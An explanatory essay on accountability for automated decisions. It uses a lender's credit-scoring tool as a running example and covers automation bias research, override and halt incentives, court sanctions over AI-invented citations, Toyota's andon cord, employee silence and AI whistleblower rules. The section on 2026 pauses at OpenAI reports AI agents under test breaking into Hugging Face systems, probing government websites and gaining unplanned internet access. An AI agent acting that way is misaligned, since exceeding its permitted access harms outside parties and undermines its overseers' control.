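*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when they rely on automated aids. Students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice less often. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit. A lender that holds its loan officers accountable only for how many applications they clear should therefore not expect them to check automated credit scores more carefully.

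The result was different with professional pilots. *Automation Bias*, an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and they had not controlled which pilots felt accountable, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. The experimenters' reminder probably added little because professional pilots already know that they answer for the safety of a flight.

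*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. In a university thesis, Wilkins cites this experiment by Shah and Bliss as one in which accountability improved performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

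All of these experiments predate today's generative AI. As of April 2026, Nyilasy and colleagues still left to future research the question of whether people who take more responsibility then behave differently, for example by escalating a problem. A bank employee who feels responsible for an AI's mistake may not check the next output more carefully.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of experiments outside automation, helps explain why accountability sometimes fails. It concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they do not know. It also helps if that person is well informed and cares about accuracy and how people reach their decisions. If people already know what the other person wants to hear, they tend to say it. For example, loan officers who know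 that the executive dislikes unusual overrides can satisfy her by making fewer of them, without checking any payslips.

### Why an employee might follow advice he doubts

An officer can follow the tool or override it, and the tool can be right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose the lender takes points off his annual rating as follows:

| Officer's decision | The tool was right | The tool was wrong |
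|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool | 0 | −1 |
| Overrides the tool | −5 | 0 |

He loses one point for accepting a wrong score, because he can say that everyone relies on the tool. He loses five points for a wrong override, because the decision was his alone. Suppose he looks at the woman's application and thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool is wrong. If he follows it, his expected loss is 0.6 points (60% of 1). If he overrides it, his expected loss is 2 points (40% of 5). He therefore expects to lose fewer points by following a recommendation that he thinks is probably wrong.

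With these penalties, overriding is the better choice for him only if he is more than 83% sure that the tool is wrong. In general, his confidence has to exceed W ÷ (W + A), where W is the penalty for a wrong override and A is the penalty for a wrong acceptance. Here that is 5 ÷ 6. If the penalties were equal, the threshold would be 50%. If the payslips make him almost certain that the tool is wrong, he will override under either set of penalties, so the difference matters mainly when he is in doubt.

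The lender can create this problem without intending to. Suppose its written policy deducts five points for either a wrong override or a wrong acceptance, but it discovers every wrong override and only one in five wrong acceptances, because it learns about bad loans far more often than about wrong declines. The employee then loses an average of one point for each wrong acceptance and faces the same incentives as in the table.

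A lender might reply that the penalties should differ because a bad loan could cost it thousands of pounds, while turning away a good customer loses only some interest. This is a fair reason to want more evidence before overriding a decline, but it leaves out the harm to the applicant who is refused. Even with equal penalties, overconfident officers would still override too often.

A better approach is to judge whether the officer made a reasonable check. If he compared the payslips with the income on his screen and recorded what he found, he should not lose points, whichever way he decided. If he never opened them, he should have to explain himself, even if the tool was right. This approach would require the lender to review accepted scores as well as overrides.

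The table assumes that the officer cares only about his rating. Many people would take a risk to help an applicant, and few calculate expected losses at work. An employer should still avoid a system in which staff must ignore their own interests to do the right thing. Officers may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, which no points system records.

### How responsibility works in law firms

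Lawyers have a more developed system for dividing this kind of responsibility. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, cover managers, supervisors, junior lawyers and non-lawyer staff in Rules 5.1 to 5.3.

| Role in a law firm | Duty under the Model Rules | Nearest role at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Managing lawyer | Make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that lawyers and other staff meet professional standards | Head of consumer lending |
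| Direct supervisor | Make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise meet those standards | Team manager |
| Junior lawyer | Follow the rules even when acting on a supervisor's orders | Loan officer |

Under Rule 5.1, a supervisor answers for a junior lawyer's misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. She can also break the rule by supervising poorly. Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, but whether to cite a nonexistent case is not an arguable question. Rule 5.3 applies similar duties to lawyers who supervise other staff, such as paralegals.

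In July 2024, the association's Formal Opinion 512 applied these rules to generative AI. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on how the firm may use it, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow the rules. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. This gives firms some flexibility but leaves a supervisor unsure how many citations she should check herself.

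Courts have their own powers to punish lawyers. A lawyer's signature on most federal court filings certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the contents. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawyer filed a motion that cited eight cases an AI tool had invented. In February 2025, the federal court in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion and they had not read it; relying on him did not excuse them.

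In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, the judge sanctioned a supervisor as well as the lawyer who had used ChatGPT. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, used it to add citations to two motions and did not verify them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not check them either, though his name was also on the motions. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Lunsford and a third lawyer, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction Butler Snow because she found that the firm had acted reasonably in trying to prevent such misconduct and in responding to it.

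In May 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the California case *Lacey v. State Farm*, ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 over a brief containing invented citations, but declined to punish any individual lawyer. A lawyer at one firm, Ellis George, had used AI to prepare an outline that contained the citations and sent it to colleagues at the other, K&L Gates, who put the material into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked it. This was another case of many hands, since either firm could have caught the error.

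The outcomes differ, but both decisions considered more than the person who had typed the prompt. At the lender, an investigator following the same approach would ask whether the loan officer checked the payslips, whether the team manager gave him time to do so, and what the executive did after receiving the analysts' letter. But lawyers are easier to judge than loan officers. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, and she knows when she signs that she will answer for it. Holding a loan officer to the same standard would be unfair if he has to clear 200 applications a day.

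The incentives in these cases are also the reverse of those in the payoff table. A lawyer who accepts an invented case risks a fine and public embarrassment, while one who needlessly discards a real case usually loses only an argument she could have made. Even so, courts have dealt with hundreds of filings containing material invented by AI, and Manasco concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers enough. The court records cannot show how many other lawyers checked their citations because they had read about these cases.

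## Who can halt an automated process

Halting the lender's tool affects every later application, so it is more disruptive than an override and takes more preparation. The lender needs another way to handle applications in the meantime (a fallback) and a rule for switching the tool back on.

If the lender halts the tool entirely, the officers can work from the payslips. At ten minutes an application, each officer can assess 48 in an eight-hour day, so the ten officers get through 480 of the 2,000 that arrive. After five days, 7,600 people are waiting, and the tool would have scored nearly all of them correctly. If the lender instead stops the tool only for applicants with several jobs, each officer has only four applications a day to assess by hand, and everyone else gets a decision as usual. But the lender can do this only if it knows which group the fault affects, and it often won't know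 this when the first odd score appears.

A restart rule names who may switch the tool back on and what evidence they need first. Without one, somebody will probably restart it under pressure to clear the backlog. For the income defect, the head of risk might wait until the developer has corrected the income field and the analysts have tested the new version on 200 old applications from people with several jobs. The lender also has to review the applications it declined before the halt, since switching off the tool doesn't correct those decisions.

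### Toyota's andon cord

The best-known example of front-line workers' power to stop work is the andon cord, a rope above Toyota's assembly lines. Workers pull it mainly to call for help, though people, including Rosenbacke and colleagues, often describe it as a way for any worker to stop the whole factory.

A Toyota booklet from 1992, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), explains how a worker can stop the line. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls a rope or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a signboard, and a supervisor hurries over to help. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends, and stops there only if the two have not solved the problem.

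Lean Blog (2026), drawing on a handbook by Liker and Meier, puts the delay between pulling the cord and the line stopping at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. If the team leader clears the problem and pulls the cord again within that time, the line doesn't stop, and most pulls end this way. Toyota UK's online guide *Andon* says the alert "automatically halts production". When a reader queried this, Toyota replied that the line stops only if nobody can resolve the issue in time.

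Pulling the cord usually doesn't reduce the factory's production, and it brings help within seconds. The system also depends on nobody being punished for a false alarm. At Toyota, pulling the cord is an expected part of the job, according to Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety*, which warns that other companies cannot get the same results by copying the cord alone.

Ford's experience supports that warning. It installed a cord at a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and trained team leaders to respond. Workers pulled the cord only twice a week. Lean Blog (2007) quotes an account that attributes this to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The low count could also mean that the plant had few defects, but Mark Graban, who writes the blog, thinks it more likely that workers did not feel safe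 raising problems.

The lender already has something like a fixed position, because its letters go out in the evening. An officer who doubts an income figure at 11 a.m. could press a button that calls a risk analyst. The tool would keep scoring while the analyst checked the payslips. If she found no fault, the letters would go out on time. If she could not rule one out by the evening, the lender would hold the decline letters to applicants with several jobs. This design suits a process with a pause before the harm occurs, so it would work much less well for an AI agent that makes payments all day.

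### Why workers with the power to stop do not use it

Many hazardous industries give workers stop-work authority, a formal permission to stop any job they consider unsafe. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) ran focus groups on why workers do or don't stop, and concluded in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that the decision depends on more than a worker's willingness. Some workers feared other people's reactions, some doubted that anyone would find them credible, and some disagreed with colleagues about the danger. Job security and experience also mattered. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping, but it needed the support of managers and the team.

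For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Havinga spent three months watching people work at a water company, partly from the passenger seats of repair trucks. Crews stopped work often and treated it as routine. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half of their jobs, because they lacked the right tools, the job needed a bigger crew, or it would have outlasted their shift. The dispatchers expected this and did not ask anyone to justify it.

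Formal procedures had much less effect. Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop work only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. The company could arrange for one, so stopping made the job safer. Almost every crew said some other checklist items were impossible, but handing over the job would have achieved nothing because the next crew would have had the same problem. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies give workers another way to get a job done, and doubt that assertiveness training is the best support.

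Their broad definition of stopping included any job that a crew left, or considered leaving, unfinished at the assigned time. Most of these cases were closer to escalating one case than to halting a process. The crews found stopping harder when customers had no water or no replacement crew was available. Halting the lender's tool with 2,000 applicants waiting resembles those harder cases. Besides limiting the disruption from a halt, a good fallback therefore makes people more willing to stop a process, because they know the work will continue some other way.

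Stop-work authority can make a worker's position worse. Havinga and colleagues note that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which turns the permission into a duty and gives the company someone to blame after an accident. The worker could then become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

Outside protection seems to matter as well. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a 1992 study of about 300 refusals to do unsafe work in Ontario. Only 16.2% of the refusals came from non-union workers. The study concluded that the workers who stood to gain most from the right to refuse had gained very little from it.

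### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose an analyst suspects a fault and has to choose between halting the tool now and letting it run until the next check. Halting costs the same whether or not the fault is real. Letting the tool run costs nothing if the fault is imaginary, but if it is real, every output until the check does some harm. The lender should therefore halt when

p × N × h > C

where p is the probability that the fault is real, N is the number of outputs before the next check, h is the average harm per output and C is the cost of stopping. If a fault spoils one output in ten and each spoiled output does £400 of harm, h is £40.

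| Probability of a fault (p) | Outputs before the next check (N) | Harm per output (h) | Expected harm | Cost of stopping (C) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | £40 | £4,000 | £1,500 | Halt |
| 5% | 500 | £40 | £1,000 | £1,500 | Keep running |
| 20% | 100 | £40 | £800 | £1,500 | Keep running, check sooner |

In the top row, the analyst thinks the fault is probably not real, but halting is still clearly right because, with 500 outputs to go, the break-even probability is only 7.5% (£1,500 ÷ £20,000). The bottom row shows the value of Toyota's quick response. If someone can check after 100 outputs instead of 500, the tool can safely keep running at the same level of suspicion.

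All four numbers are easy to get wrong. The harm has to include applicants' losses as well as the lender's. The cost of stopping has to include the delay to everyone else. N should run to the check that would find the fault, which for the income defect might not be a random monthly sample. The rule also works badly for a harm that is very unlikely but enormous and irreversible, because a small mistake in p then changes the answer completely.

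### Why an employee halts too rarely

As with overrides, the person who has to act has different incentives from the lender. Suppose an officer is allowed to halt the tool but loses £300 of his bonus for a false alarm. If he ignores a real fault, the total harm is £20,000 (500 outputs at £40 each), but applicants and the lender bear most of it, and he bears only 1%, or £200.

With a 20% chance that the fault is real, halting the tool costs him £240 on average (80% of £300), while keeping quiet costs him £40 (20% of £200). He therefore keeps quiet, although a halt would have avoided £4,000 of expected harm for £1,500. He will halt the tool only if he is more than 60% sure that the fault is real (£300 ÷ £500), but the right threshold for everyone concerned is 7.5%. If he is between 7.5% and 60% sure, the tool keeps running when it should stop.

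Graban describes the same imbalance on an assembly line. A worker who pulls the cord faces immediate consequences, as a lamp lights and a supervisor walks over. The consequences of not pulling it appear later, somewhere else, and aren't attributed to anyone in particular.

Abolishing the £300 penalty creates the opposite problem. The officer would lose nothing by halting at the slightest doubt, but each halt would cost the lender £1,500. Promising not to punish officers therefore works better for calling an analyst, which costs little, than for halting the process. The lender can let all its officers call an analyst and let only the risk function halt the process, as in the responsibility matrix. The head of risk may be too cautious, though, since nobody will thank him for the loans that go through.

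Another solution is to decide in advance when to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by a set amount, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The lender could stop the tool for a group whenever officers record the same reason for ten overrides in a week. No single officer would then have to take the blame for a false alarm. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a low one disrupts safe work while a high one lets danger through.

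### Naming the person and testing the stop

A company can document all of this and still be unable to halt an automated process. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any organisation that claims someone can halt its AI. The organisation should publish the name of that person, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number that an outsider could measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It should also show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

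The lender would have to admit that nobody has stopped the tool since its analysts recommended a halt 45 days ago. A stop button of the kind the EU's AI Act requires is of little use if the only person with the password is away, so the lender could test its own on a quiet afternoon. The analyst on duty would call a halt, and an internal auditor would time how long the tool kept producing scores and check whether the officers could work from payslips.

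The proposal does not specify how many people should have this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire rocket launches, in which a single "no-go" from any station stops the launch. But launches are rare and cannot be undone, while the lender makes 2,000 decisions a day and can correct many of its mistakes. Suppose each of the ten officers could halt the whole tool and had a 1% chance of doing so needlessly each day. The lender should expect two needless halts in a month of 20 working days, each costing £1,500. With 100 people, it should expect one every day. Staff who disliked the tool could also use the power to block it.

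To limit such problems, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor's emergency stop should be short unless an independent body extends it, and that there should be a fast right of appeal. The lender could adapt this by letting the analyst on duty halt the tool for one day and requiring the head of risk to confirm anything longer. The number of halts is also useful information, but Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating it as a score, because many halts can mean either good supervision or a bad system.

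Nobody has shown that the proposal works. The paper acknowledges that the theories it draws on do not establish this, and it discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, an organisation can easily publish these four facts, and it is hard to think of a good reason for not knowing them.

Few companies seem to have tested how they would respond if their AI failed. *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders in early 2026. Nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures. These figures rely on the leaders' own accounts. The accounting firm Grant Thornton, which ran the survey, also sells advice on AI, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

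A company also cannot halt a system it does not know about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running, though they call the figure rough and a vendor of control tools paid for the survey. They propose giving every agent an owner and an expiry date, so that an agent everyone has forgotten would stop when nobody renewed it.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

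OpenAI halted some of its own work after AI agents it was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

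On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, which gave it a second reason to slow down. The company voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment.

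OpenAI restarted work gradually. It brought back a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each piece of work could resume. Safety research got priority in the move to the new systems. The largest planned training run waited until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Smaller-scale work was the fallback. This approach is much closer to the lender's narrow halt than to a full shutdown.

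OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts as saying that investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone.

The company also adopted a rule for future alerts that resembles the andon cord. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all get a call. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so doubt leads to a stop, as it does at Toyota. But software can do much more in 30 minutes than an assembly line can in 30 seconds. OpenAI also does not say whether one team can pause the work if the other two disagree.

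OpenAI paused training again in September, and reports differ on the reason. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed it to a research model that had gained limited internet access that month.

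The dates fit Reuters's account better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began around 20 September, before the disclosure. OpenAI may also have stopped its work in stages, with each report describing a different stage.

OpenAI had said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It restarted after testing its defences, fixing the weaknesses it found and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks later. OpenAI had published no threshold that outsiders could use to judge whether its confidence was justified. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's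 internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI only partly meets the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues. It has used its ability to stop a process, and some dates and durations are known, but no person is named. In its two posts on the summer pause, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision or say whether the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, took part. Reports on the September pause attribute it only to the company. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a safety team stopped the training or senior executives did so at the safety team's request.

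Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations in 2026. In February, it had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In mid-August, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

One argument a laboratory has against pausing is that its rivals will carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a laboratory that stops alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. Under the halting rule, competition means that a laboratory loses more by stopping, and that stopping avoids less harm if a rival would have caused the same harm anyway. OpenAI nevertheless stopped twice in three months while its rivals kept working. A leading laboratory can evidently tolerate short pauses, but two weeks is too short to show whether it would accept a pause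 of six months.

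## Whether employees report problems, and through which channels

A loan officer who cannot halt the tool can still report the income defect. If he doesn't, the lender can detect it only through its monthly sample and occasional customer complaints. Complaints are unlikely to make up for his silence, since only 2.3% of companies disclose a mechanism for complaining about AI. Whether he reports the defect depends on what he expects to happen afterwards and whom he can tell.

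### Why people stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that 34 (85%) had at least once kept an important concern from their boss. Twelve feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and 11 feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, and nine expected retaliation or punishment. The sample is small and does not represent workers in general, but it suggests that a rule against firing people who speak up would leave some of their fears unaddressed, such as the fear that colleagues will see them as complainers.

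Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational Silence* that silence can spread throughout an organisation once most staff believe that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. They traced these beliefs to managers who fear criticism and who assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. The paper is theoretical, but its argument fits the lender's risk function. The executive has never threatened the analysts, but she hasn't answered their letter for 45 days, and the next analyst with a concern will probably remember that when deciding whether to speak up.

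People also doubt their own judgement. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes unspoken rules that employees follow, including that they need solid data or a solution before speaking up. An AI tool makes that rule harder to satisfy, because the officer can show only a few odd declines from a tool that is right 97% of the time.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. It defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for feedback, and teams that did those things performed better. However, the study covered only one company, and performing well may also make a team feel safe. Because the belief belongs to a team, an officer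 might talk freely to his team manager and still say nothing in front of the executive.

These reasons for silence affect each other. Roughly, the officer will report the defect when

p × q × V > C

where p is how sure he is that the defect is real, q is the chance that anyone will act on his report, V is what fixing the defect is worth to him and C is the trouble he expects. Suppose he would put up with £1,000 of trouble to get it fixed, is 50% sure that he is right and sees a 20% chance of action. Reporting is then worth £100 to him. If he expects £150 of trouble, he stays silent.

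Any one of several changes would be enough to make him speak up. A believable promise of protection might halve the trouble to £75. A manager who acted on 40% of reports would double the value of reporting to £200. Seeing that colleagues had overridden similar scores might make him 80% sure, which would raise the value to £160. But if he thinks nobody will ever act, reporting is worth nothing to him, and no promise of protection will persuade him. He may also assume that one of the other nine has already reported the problem.

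### Staff who hide their own use of AI

Employees find it even harder to report a problem when doing so means admitting they broke a rule. Suppose a loan officer drafts his decline letters with a public chatbot, against the lender's rules, and notices that it has made up a reason for refusing an applicant. He can't warn the lender without admitting that he used the chatbot.

In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than half of the employees said they hid their use of AI. ASIS International reports a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries in which 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey in which 16% of employees were using AI systems that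 their employer had explicitly banned, and 40% of those said they were doing "whatever it takes" to complete their work. These figures depend on people admitting to something they would rather conceal, so the true figures may be higher.

Employees can have good reason to hide their AI use. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments in which participants expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and observers did rate AI users as lazier and less competent than people who had other kinds of help.

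The lender could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports a problem with an unapproved tool. It would lose some of its power to enforce the ban, but it would find out which tools its staff use. HRreview reports that more than a third of executives lacked full visibility or control over the tools their staff used. The promise should not cover an officer who knowingly leaks customers' data, or officers could escape discipline for deliberate leaks by reporting them.

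### Whether staff know how to report and expect action

Outten & Golden's *OG Survey Report* (2026), a general workplace survey, found that 73% of respondents felt comfortable voicing concerns or dissent, 10% did not, and 17% could not say. Among women, 68% felt comfortable. The survey was not about AI, and Outten & Golden is an employment law firm, which may gain clients if workplaces look risky. Its figures are compatible with the 85% in the 2003 interviews, since someone who usually feels comfortable speaking up may still have kept quiet once.

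Evidence about AI workers is less encouraging but also less precise. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, describes interviews with current and former employees and contractors at leading AI developers. It found that a large share of them did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One person wrote of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

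AIWI gives no percentages, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The companies could settle the question by surveying their staff anonymously, but AIWI says none of them publishes evidence on how well its training works.

A low number of reports does not prove that a company has few problems. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only an association, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Still, a board that sees no reports about AI should ask whether staff know where to send them.

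### The channels, from line manager to press

Telling the line manager is the quickest option. At the lender, the team manager would hear about the defect the same day and could check a few applications herself. The officer would rely for protection mostly on her goodwill, plus whatever employment law gives him. She might not want to hear that her team has been sending out wrong declines, or she might pass the problem on in a single sentence that leaves out the second employer. OpenAI (2026) tells managers in its *Raising Concerns Policy* to escalate concerns promptly. If a manager doesn't, nobody else may know the conversation took place, so the officer should follow up with a short email.

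A risk or ethics team usually understands the tool better and has less to lose if the lender stops using it. An analyst could compare the officer's case with overrides by the other nine. But the team may only be able to recommend action. The officer should also find out whose interests the team serves. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act for the company and not for the person who made it. At an AI laboratory, the experts best able to understand a concern may have made the decision being criticised.

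An anonymous line hides the sender's name from the people who read the report, usually compliance staff. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that might identify someone who uses its Integrity Line, and compliance staff can ask follow-up questions through the system. The contents can still identify the sender. If the officer describes the woman's two jobs, anyone who can open her file will see who handled it. If he leaves out too much, nobody can investigate, which OpenAI warns may happen with vague reports of misconduct. He could instead ask the lender to check every applicant with two employers, a request any of the ten officers might have made. An analyst is easier to identify, since only a few people have seen the test results.

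The board is the obvious place to report a concern about an executive, because it has authority over the executives. Larger British banks and insurers must appoint a non-executive director as a "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee how they handle such reports. Directors can protect the employee who reported by questioning or replacing the executive, but they meet only a few times a year, and somebody else often decides which reports reach them. At OpenAI, the compliance team may escalate an AI safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found nothing in the company's policy that lets an employee who disagrees with the outcome appeal it or go directly to that committee.

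A regulator is outside the employer's control, and people who report to one often gain legal protection and may also gain money. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a US Justice Department programme that pays significant awards for reports of corporate misconduct, and warns that the programme may make it harder for companies to persuade staff to report internally. But the regulator may lack power over the particular harm, or take months to act. Legal protection also tends to mean a right to sue after the employer has retaliated, so an employee who is fired may have no income while the case proceeds.

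A report to the press reaches the most readers, including the employer, and gives the sender the least protection. OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Its appendix for European staff says EU law may protect someone who goes public after an internal or official report did not lead to appropriate action in time. The law may also protect a person who reasonably sees an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or who expects that telling an authority would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. An officer who gave the woman's file to a journalist could lose his job and expose her finances, and he could not take the story back if he was wrong. Leaks can still reveal what the people affected could not have found themselves, as they did in STAT's reporting on naviHealth.

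Employees do not always have to report a problem internally before going outside. OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. Most employees still seem to start internally. According to a 2021 report on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which AIWI cites, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise their concerns within their organisation.

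Reporting a problem internally first can be risky. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This does not prove that internal channels are more dangerous, because if most people use them, most retaliation cases will involve them. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it does not cover someone who tells only their employer.

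AIWI therefore recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. This is sensible for a researcher who believes her laboratory is hiding a dangerous model, but most loan officers would not hire a lawyer to report a concern about two payslips. If reporting ordinary problems feels that risky, the lender will hear about very few of them.

### What the rules require and whom they leave out

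Under the reporting control in ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets up a process for raising concerns about its role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified people to handle reports, and protection from reprisals. The control is broad enough to cover a loan officer who reports a problem with an income field, but the standard is voluntary and an employee cannot sue under it.

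California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against the employees it covers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give those employees an anonymous reporting channel. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

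The Act protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Wrongly declining 20 people a day falls far below that threshold. A Californian loan officer would have to rely on an older state law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

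The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive generally requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, as OpenAI's European appendix explains.

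The AI Act's rules on credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, so a European loan officer who reports that he has no time to check scores is not yet reporting a breach of them. He might still be able to rely on the directive's coverage of data protection or consumer protection law.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger. Workers could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department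 or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the bill would cover the lender's staff. The Legal 500 says the bill protects current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, refers to people "developing and deploying AI", which sounds broad enough to include a bank's staff.

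| Rule | Workers it leaves out | Harms it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 control | Everyone at a company that has not adopted it | None in principle, but it gives no legal remedy |
| SB 53 | Contractors, employees with no role in managing critical safety risks, and staff of companies that only use AI | Anything short of catastrophic risk that does not breach the Act |
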